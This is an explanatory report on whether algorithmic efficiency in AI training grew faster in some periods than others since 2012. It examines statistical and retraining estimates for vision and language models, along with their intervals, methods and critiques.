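# Has algorithmic efficiency in AI grown faster in some periods than others since 2012?

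## What efficiency growth means and why the time window matters

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence measures how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. This training compute is counted in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Developers can get a better model by using more compute, or they can find a better design, training procedure or dataset and reach the old level of performance with fewer operations. Since 2020, several groups have estimated how fast the required compute falls, with results ranging from under 2x a year to about 60x a year. The larger estimates tend to come from more recent studies, which could mean that progress has sped up, but those studies also measured different things in different ways.

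*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress is mostly intellectual work, which AI systems may take over relatively early. Researchers therefore watch for changes in its pace. If AI were already speeding up AI research, faster efficiency growth should be one sign of it.

### Matching a model with less compute

The usual way of measuring efficiency goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the operations that later designs needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as many operations per pass.

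The efficiency growth rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls in a year. At 3x a year, a developer needs one third as much compute a year later. Many studies report the same information as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed falls by half. A halving time of T months converts to a yearly factor as follows:

factor per year = 2^(12/T)

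| Halving time (months) | Efficiency growth rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7x a year |
| 9 | 2.5x a year |
| 8 | 2.8x a year |
| 4.6 | 6x a year |

The conversion from halving time to yearly growth is far from linear, so a small error in a short halving time becomes a large error in the growth rate. Cutting a halving time from 4 months to 3 doubles the yearly factor from 8x to 16x, while cutting it from 16 months to 15 hardly changes the factor.

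### The scaling law and effective compute

For language models the standard measure of performance is pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting held-out text, where lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to one equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training data. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The term A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite training data. Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token through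 the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters takes about four more.

Two models from Google DeepMind illustrate what the law implies for efficiency. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute budget but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the original data and corrected the law's constants to E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.35, B = 2085 and b = 0.37. With the unrounded constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla.

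How much compute did the better split save? At Gopher's level of loss, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter needs about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Gopher took. At Chinchilla's level the answer is different. A developer who kept the data at 300 billion tokens and only enlarged the model would need some 2.2 trillion parameters, and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. So the same improvement is worth 2x or 7x depending on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raised this problem about the AlexNet measure: an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, and a hard one makes them look like nearly the whole story. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and it produced several of the estimates compared below.)

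Effective compute extends the scaling law to cover improvement over time. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, built it into the law by replacing N and D with quantities that grow on their own as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0))

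Y is the year in which a model appeared, Y0 is the reference year, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which researchers learn to make better use of parameters and data. Since compute is proportional to parameters (N) times data (D), the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance therefore halves every 8 months. Part of g_D may come from cleaner data rather than better algorithms, and the fit cannot separate the two.

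This construction assumes that an improvement multiplies compute by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. But some improvements multiply it by a larger factor in larger runs, and the experiments in Hans Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that these scale-dependent gains make up most of the measured progress in pretraining. Steve Byrnes gives an illustration in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch to a new architecture in 2018, and its advantage over the old one is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If they then change only the size of their models, measured efficiency could still rise tenfold over those seven years, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the switch. Faster efficiency growth may therefore partly reflect faster growth in compute.

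### Three periods, and windows that contain one another

From 2012 to about 2019, model architectures were changing. Convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, became the standard in computer vision. The best language models of 2012 were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Epoch AI describes these models as struggling to form coherent sentences. The transformer, a 2017 design that processes all the tokens in a passage in parallel, then replaced recurrent networks.

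Between 2020 and 2023, the basic architecture stayed much the same while training runs grew. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase, so developers built larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same compute.

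Reasoning models have been publicly available since September 2024. Developers train them, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. This training is part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Every model that advanced the frontier on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Pretraining loss was a good enough measure for the years of scaling, but it misses most of what reasoning training adds.

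The boundaries between periods are rough. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in compute scaling to around 2018, before the start of the period associated with it, and the months between late 2023 and September 2024 do not clearly belong to either of the later periods.

A more serious problem is that the published studies do not divide time in this way. Hernandez and Brown cover 2012 to 2019. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) also starts from 2012, and Ho and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023. The longer windows contain the shorter ones, so an estimate for 2012 to 2023 averages in the eight years before 2020 and does not show the pace from 2020 to 2023.

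An average growth rate can hide large changes within the period. At a steady 2.8x a year, the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor of about 83,000 over eleven years. The total would be roughly the same if efficiency growth sped up from 2x a year until 2020 to 7x a year afterwards, or if it slowed from 3.5x to 1.6x.

Real estimates come from curves fitted to many models rather than from two endpoints, which makes the time windows even harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues had relatively little data from before 2017, so their estimate, nominally for 2012 to 2023, depends heavily on later models. Their equation also assumes one constant rate throughout, and they say it is not suited to detecting finer speedups or slowdowns.

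Subtracting the 2012 to 2019 estimate from the 2012 to 2023 one does not give the growth for 2019 to 2023, because the two estimates cover different tasks. Hernandez and Brown's main figure is for recognising images, while the 2024 study is about predicting text. Studies that begin in 2023 avoid the overlap in years, but they use benchmark scores instead of loss and include some post-training, so both the period and the method differ from those of the earlier studies.

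### What the confidence intervals cover

Most of these estimates come with a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95 times if repeated on 100 fresh datasets, provided its assumptions hold. Researchers often compute the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from their data with repeats allowed, refitting the equation to each sample, and seeing how much the estimates vary.

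In the version of the language-model study that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the central estimate of the halving time is about 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. The interval describes uncertainty about a single average over the whole window, so it doesn't show whether progress was faster in some years than in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for efficiency improvements of roughly 2x to 6x a year. A reader could take that for a range of observed speeds, but it is close to the interval in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, which was 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year.

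Intervals also leave out errors in the assumptions. With their preferred equation alone, Ho and colleagues got a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, and pooling results from different equations widened it to 2 to 22 months. Even the wider interval depends on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

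An interval can also be much too narrow for reasons unrelated to AI. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that one of their scaling exponents lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did only 400 to 500. The interval was too narrow because their fitting program had stopped too early.

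### Four quantities under one name

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to at least four quantities, and they need not grow at the same rate.

Pretraining efficiency grows as the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss falls. The 2024 language-model study estimates this growth and, by design, excludes anything done to a model after pretraining.

Efficiency including post-training is measured more broadly, usually by benchmark scores, so that gains from reinforcement learning also count. Public data on post-training compute are scarce, and no estimate fully captures the contribution of post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies growth in training compute of about 4.5x a year by pretraining efficiency gains of about 3x and a further 3x for post-training, and estimates that effective compute grows more than 30x a year. The post-training figure is an informal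 estimate from the AI developer Anthropic, which, as Epoch AI notes, gave no reasoning for it.

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates it at 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Followers have an advantage over leaders because they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The compute used to train the larger model usually isn't counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A high rate of catch-up therefore does not imply that the most capable models are improving at that rate. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet figure is technically also a catch-up measure, but for designs trained from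 scratch.

Price decline is the fall in the dollar cost of training or running a model of a given quality. It reflects better algorithms, but also cheaper chips, fuller use of the hardware and competition between sellers, so prices can fall much faster than algorithms improve. Hernandez and Brown report that the operations needed to reach one level of image-recognition accuracy fell 10-fold in about four years, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost 184-fold from the contest's starting benchmark. Prices for running models can also be mistaken for evidence about training. Byrnes compares three well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year that seem to confirm one another, and points out that two concern training while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

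Policy papers sometimes combine these quantities. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single historical range of 3x to 60x a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The 3x figure is for pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and the 60x figure is for catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025.

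## Statistical estimates from published vision and language models, 2012 to 2023

Researchers can estimate efficiency growth without training any models by fitting an equation to published results, in which performance depends on compute, data and the date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same compute and data, researchers attribute the difference to better algorithms. Two studies of this kind produced the best-known figures for the years before 2024. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months for image recognition and about every eight months for language.

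### Image recognition

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most papers don't report training compute, so they estimated it from each model's architecture, dataset size and number of passes over the data. They took at most three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older models because they found the accuracy reported for these unreliable, and models designed by automated search because these probably scale differently.

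Their measure of performance is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with its first guess. Apart from random noise, they modelled it as a product of two terms:

accuracy = s(u) × s(v), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

u = a0 + a_year × (year − 2012) + a_comp × log(compute)

v = b0 + b_year × (year − 2012) + b_data × log(images)

The function s rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model needs both enough effective compute (u) and enough effective data (v), because a large amount of one can't make up for a severe lack of the other.

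A year of algorithmic progress raises u by a_year, and a doubling of compute raises it by a_comp × ln 2. Progress therefore matches one doubling of compute in (a_comp/a_year) × ln 2 years, which is the halving time. The central estimates of 0.154 for a_comp and 0.159 for a_year give 0.67 years, or 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu instead report the mean over their bootstrap samples, which is 8.95 months (2.5x a year). The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months (about 10x to 1.4x a year) and includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining models. The corresponding estimate for data efficiency was small and not distinguishable from zero.

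Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. For each pair of an older and a newer model, they changed the date, the compute and the data from the old values to the new ones, one at a time and in every possible order, and averaged the effect of each change. Economists call this average a Shapley value. Depending on the pair of models, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement, compute for roughly 30% to 50%, and data for up to 28%. The share of algorithms is highest between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network from 2016, and lowest between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a much larger network that Google published in 2019.

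The share of algorithms fell mainly because compute and data grew faster between the later models. The fall is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because the equation uses the same a_year for every year and so can't show a slowdown even if one occurred. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. They would have preferred to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year, but their dataset was small and most of its models came from the later years, so the estimates would have been too noisy to use.

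In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much the choice of an easy or a hard target matters:

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The last row would mean that compute requirements fell by a factor of about 250,000 in a year. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, and the best models without extra training data had reached about 87% by 2021. Studies that use recent models' accuracy as the target will therefore tend to find faster progress than studies that use AlexNet's, even if algorithms improved steadily throughout.

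### Language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the same approach to language models. The two studies share a method and most of its assumptions, so their similar answers are not fully independent evidence.

The group collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The benchmarks were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. For 231 models they had the test score, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size that the equation requires. In the main analysis they kept no more than three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of these. They also excluded distilled models, so their figure leaves out distillation, one source of the savings behind the much higher catch-up estimates for 2023 to 2025.

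Their preferred equation is the Chinchilla scaling law with a time trend in each term:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−a_year × t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−b_year × t)

Here t is the number of years since the reference year, and A and B differ by benchmark. The equation leaves out the minimum loss E because the data were too poor to estimate it.

The growth rates of effective parameters and effective data are g_N = a_year/a and g_D = b_year/b. Each doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate:

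T_N = (a/a_year) × ln 2 and T_D = (b/b_year) × ln 2

Because the two growth rates add, the combined doubling time T_C follows from:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The March 2024 version of the paper gives a = 0.068, a_year = 0.004, b = 0.040 and b_year = 0.036. With these values, effective parameters double in nearly 12 years and effective data in 9.2 months, so effective compute doubles in about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues found a median doubling time of 8.4 months (2.7x a year) across their bootstrap samples, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. As a check, they assumed that developers split compute optimally between parameters and data, and calculated that algorithmic progress takes 8.6 months to reduce loss as much as doubling compute would.

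Almost all of this progress appears in the data term, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu found nearly all of theirs in the compute term. This contrast is weak evidence of a real difference, because the language study's data constrain total progress much better than its split between the two terms. Bootstrap samples with a high a_year tend to have a low b_year, and neither differs significantly from zero by itself.

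### How much depends on the equation

Ho and colleagues tested 90 versions of the equation, combining 15 forms with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. The forms differ in whether progress affects parameters, data or both, and in which constants vary between benchmarks. They compared the versions by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and measuring the error in predicting the omitted model.

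In the March version, the preferred equation had an average squared error of 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the best one. The group preferred the slightly less accurate equation because it had two fewer parameters and gave a single rate of progress for all three benchmarks. Equations with no algorithmic progress had errors of about 0.063 or more, so allowing for progress removes almost a quarter of the prediction error. This reduction is good evidence that algorithms improved, but much weaker evidence about how fast, because equations that predict about equally well can give quite different halving times.

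The table shows the median halving time in months for several versions of the fit in the March 2024 paper and in the revised NeurIPS paper. A model may train on the same dataset many times, so the amount of training data depends on whether repeated passes count.

| Version of the fit | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, repeated passes ignored | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
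| With a term for the minimum possible loss | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| All models kept, with correlated errors within a paper | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Repeated passes counted in full, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Repeated passes counted in full, unknown cases set to one pass | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Repeated passes counted at a declining value, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Repeated passes counted at a declining value, unknown cases set to one pass | 9.2 | 5.8 |
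| Several equations pooled | 7.8 | 7.5 |

The median doubling times for efficiency range from 1.7 to 9.2 months, equivalent to gains of about 130x and 2.5x a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the versions that count repeated passes over the training data in full, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes and a model learns little from the later ones. The interval around the 1.7-month estimate also includes negative values, so that version detects no statistically significant progress. But the way repeated text is counted can change the estimate as much as a large acceleration would, even though it has no bearing on how fast algorithms improved.

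They also tried an equation that used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. It gave halving times of one to five months, but they rejected it because it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as equal to one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens.

### Tests for a change in the rate

Several variants of the equation relax the assumption of one constant rate for the whole period.

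The most direct test allows the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year. Ho and colleagues ran it with cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. For every cutoff, the median halving time was shorter afterwards, which would mean faster progress, but the difference was marginal except for the 2017 cutoff, where it was very pronounced. The group concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

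The 2020 cutoff is the most useful here because it compares 2012 to 2019 with 2020 to 2023 using the same benchmarks and equation. It shows at most a slight acceleration. The large difference at the 2017 cutoff is hard to interpret because there were few usable models from before that year, which makes the earlier rate especially uncertain. Researchers also tried five cutoffs, and the largest of five differences tends to look more impressive than a single comparison chosen in advance.

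Better algorithms might also change the exponents a and b, so that each increase in model size or data brings a larger improvement than before. One variant allowed progress only through exponents that drift over time. It predicted about as badly as equations with no progress, and the estimated drift was close to zero. In a variant with both drifting exponents and the usual time trend, the time trend accounted for nearly all the progress. The group therefore treated changes in the exponents as negligible.

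A related variant gave transformers different exponents from older architectures. In the March version, it predicted slightly worse than the preferred equation, with an error of 0.050 against 0.049. In the NeurIPS version, it predicted better, with a best error of 0.044 against 0.047, although the text of the revised paper still describes the preferred equation as better. The difference is small, but different exponents would mean that the advantage of transformers changes with scale, which the preferred equation does not allow.

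The transformer could also have brought a one-time jump. To measure it, Ho and colleagues multiplied the loss predicted for transformers by a constant factor. In the NeurIPS version, the architecture lowers the loss by 5.4%. At 10^25 FLOP, that reduction is equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5 times. The March estimate was 7.2 times. By either figure, the transformer accounts for a fifth or a little more of the algorithmic gains over nine years, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

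A jump of this size can make steady progress look uneven. The pooled estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, or 3.0x a year. If the transformer supplied 9.6x of that at once and the remaining gains came at a steady rate, that rate was 2.4x a year. Growth would then average 5x a year in a three-year window containing the jump and 2.4x a year in the windows on either side.

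Ho and colleagues refitted their equation to the 127 models that were not transformers and estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. (A negative halving time means that compute requirements were rising.) With the corrected data, the 90% interval was −11.7 to 8.0 months. Neither result is precise enough to compare with the rate after the transformer was introduced.

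The Chinchilla scaling law was one of the best-known advances of 2020 to 2023, but the estimate of its benefit fell considerably between versions of the study by Ho and colleagues. In March 2024, they calculated that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The revised factors are 1.25 and 1.6. If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, the revised factors equal about two and a half to five months of average progress. Epoch AI's web summary of the study still lists the gain as 8 to 16 months.

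An appendix offers a simpler check, mostly of the second period. Ho and colleagues picked out models that performed about as well as a chosen reference model and looked at how their compute fell over time, rather than fitting an equation to all the models. The March version gives a halving time of 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 transformer, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The NeurIPS version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, a later transformer. These halving times are equivalent to efficiency growth of 1.7x to 4.1x a year. Each estimate is based on a handful of models, and the group does not rely on them. But they provide no sign that, once the transformer was in place, efficiency grew much faster than the March estimate of 2.7x a year for the whole period.

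Ho and colleagues also calculated how much of the improvement in language models came from algorithms, and found the same pattern as in image recognition. Algorithms account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only 13% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to Gopher in 2021. Ho and colleagues thought faster growth in compute was a more likely explanation than slower innovation after the transformer, since the cutoff tests showed no slowdown after 2018.

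### Why the published interval widened

The March 2024 abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, based on the preferred equation alone. The NeurIPS version's abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, based on many equations pooled together. Most of the widening comes from the pooling.

The March paper also had a pooled interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months, but not in its abstract. In a note to the revised paper, Ho and colleagues list the 95% intervals for both:

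| 95% interval (months) | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Pooled equations | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The intervals widened even in a like-for-like comparison, for two reasons. The group rechecked the data and corrected errors, and it changed how it pooled the equations. At first it used the ten specifications with the lowest prediction errors, which could include the same equation several times with different penalties. In the revision it used each form of the equation once, with its best penalty. The new pool better reflects how much estimates differ between equations, but it also includes some equations that predict less well.

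The corrections shortened the median doubling time for the preferred equation from 8.4 to 6.1 months, apparently because the fitted exponent on data, b, fell from 0.040 to 0.030 while the yearly coefficient, b_year, hardly changed. If extra data improve a model less than previously thought, more data are needed to match the same yearly improvement, so the doubling time for effective data drops from 9.2 to 6.6 months.

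For the preferred equation, the slow end of the interval barely changed, but the fast end went from a halving time of 4.5 months to 2.4 months, or from about 6x a year to 32x. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such short halving times and that they report them for transparency. A fast end of 0.9 months, as in the pooled interval, would mean about 10,000x a year, and they never observed a saving that large in their data, even over the whole period.

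### Thin data and changing tests

The evidence is limited for large models as well as for the early years. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, whereas Gopher, a large model, used about 5 × 10^23. The estimates for 2020 to 2023 therefore depend heavily on models far smaller than the leading ones of those years.

Models from the same paper also tend to be similar. Ho and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between their errors, so three models from one paper provide less information than three from separate papers. Accounting for this correlation directly, instead of limiting the number of models per paper, left the March estimate almost unchanged but shortened the revised estimate from 6.1 to 4.5 months.

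Changes in testing are a more specific problem for comparisons between periods because they happened at particular times. The study derives its scores from perplexity, the exponential of the model's loss, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching one recurrent network from whole words to word pieces, without otherwise changing its architecture, lowered perplexity by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect this switch to exaggerate the improvement from about the time of the first GPT model in 2018. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to nearly four years of progress.

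Some checks support the estimated average rate for the whole period. Most models tested on a given benchmark used vocabularies of similar size, and adding a term for vocabulary hardly changed the results. About 85% of the models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, and most of the rest had trained on both. Keeping only the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the full set. These checks provide less evidence about whether a change in testing around 2018 contributed to the apparent speedup.

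How much of the growth in context length, the amount of text a model can take into account, should count as algorithmic progress depends on the definition. Longer contexts make the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that growth in context length lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Some of that growth came from better algorithms, so it would be wrong to exclude all of it, but its timing could affect the measured pace of progress.

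### When compute grows with the calendar

The most basic difficulty is that developers increased compute and data while they improved their algorithms. Suppose dataset size had grown at a perfectly steady rate, so that log D = c + k × t. The data term would then depend on time only through the sum b × k + b_year, so a high b with slow algorithmic progress would fit exactly as well as a low b with fast progress. In practice, some models used more data than was typical for their date and others used less, and the estimate depends entirely on those differences.

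Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments, so those amounts depend partly on algorithm quality. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, part of the algorithms' effect is attributed to the data, and the fit underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the fit overestimates it. Whitfill proves this under mild conditions for a simplified equation with only a data term, but doesn't claim to know which tendency is stronger.

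Some evidence suggests that the growth of effective data is overestimated. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, b is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 0.04. The growth rate of effective data is b_year/b, so if b is nine times too low and b_year is right, the growth rate is nine times too high. Growth of 2.5x a year would fall to 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

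Ho and colleagues noticed the discrepancy. They suggest that it arises because most of their models fall in a range of compute where the Chinchilla law and the earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes. Another possible cause is that their equation omits E, the minimum loss, and so needs smaller exponents to describe the same curve. When they added E, the exponents stayed about the same, but the fit put E at roughly zero for WikiText-103. No model can predict text perfectly, so that estimate suggests that E could not be determined from the data, and the test doesn't show that omitting E was harmless.

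To gauge the possible size of the bias, Whitfill simulated results using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the language study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of the algorithms had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much algorithms are assumed to differ between developers. The bias could also change over time. If the best algorithms became concentrated in the companies with the largest datasets after 2020, the fit would underestimate progress in those years and could hide a real acceleration.

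Another criticism concerns efficiency gains that depend on the scale of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how large this effect is in the projections from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With the historical increase in compute, efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it grew 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

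In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes calls the eight-month figure mostly an artefact of the method. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says he is far from an expert on the subject. His figure excludes gains from better training data and from methods for handling long texts, both of which can affect Ho and colleagues' estimate, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

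Ho and colleagues describe a sharp increase in training compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate. If these critics are right, this increase could make efficiency appear to grow faster after 2017 even if researchers were finding improvements no faster than before.

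## Experiments that retrain models under fixed conditions

Researchers who train models themselves can hold the data and the target constant and change only the algorithm, so they don't have to infer from published results whether a better score came from a better algorithm or from more data. That was the main difficulty with the statistical estimates. But researchers can afford such experiments only with small models, so their results apply most directly to training runs far smaller than those of leading developers.

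### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known image-recognition networks on ImageNet until each one matched the accuracy of an AlexNet that they had also trained. The target was to include the correct label among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes it needed over them. They used nearly the same settings for every network and did very little tuning. For EfficientNet, the most efficient design, they relied on information from its developers.

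| Most efficient network so far | Year | Saving compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44x |

The 44-fold reduction in compute means that the compute required halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7x a year. Going by publication years, it grew about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2014, 1.7x from 2014 to 2017 and 1.4x from 2017 to 2019. Six networks are too few to establish a slowdown, but this series shows no sign of acceleration before 2020.

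Small choices in training had a large effect on the measured saving. In the standard training schedule, the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the network's parameters) dropped tenfold after 30 passes through the data, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy immediately after the drop. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often doubled or even quadrupled the measured saving while hardly changing final accuracy. AlexNet itself had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the overall saving from 44x to 30x. The yearly rate is less sensitive, because 30x over seven years is still 1.6x a year.

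They also compared pairs of systems on other tasks:

| Task | Older and newer system | Saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at ResNet-50's accuracy | ResNet-50, EfficientNet | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT, transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
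| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, its later rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

For translation and games, Hernandez and Brown used reported figures for training compute instead of retraining the systems. Seq2Seq, a recurrent network from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of two transformers in the original 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and matched Seq2Seq's translation performance a fifth of the way through training. The compute needed to reach that performance therefore fell by a factor of 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.2 × 3.3 × 10^18), or 61.

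That is 3.9x a year, more than twice the rate for image recognition. But both translation comparisons end with the transformer, so they cover the years leading up to an unusually large advance. The results for Go and Dota 2 each come from one research group improving its own system over a short time. Hernandez and Brown say these results describe a different regime from field-wide progress.

Before 2020, efficiency grew at different rates for different tasks, and these differences were as large as many of the supposed differences between periods. Comparing image recognition before 2020 with language models after 2020 could therefore make a long-standing gap between the two fields look like an acceleration.

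### What a low target leaves out

Hernandez and Brown thought that 44x might greatly understate algorithmic progress, because their measure starts only when some system has reached the target. AlexNet was itself a major advance, and scaling up an earlier system to match it might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but the series starts at 1x with AlexNet and leaves out any saving it made over earlier systems. They give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. Scaling up DQN to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. A series that began with AlphaGo would leave out this saving.

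A low target also puts later designs at a disadvantage. Researchers usually choose a network's size and settings for the best final accuracy, and only AlexNet had been optimised for AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to better suit the low target, the compute needed to reach it fell by a factor of 2.1.

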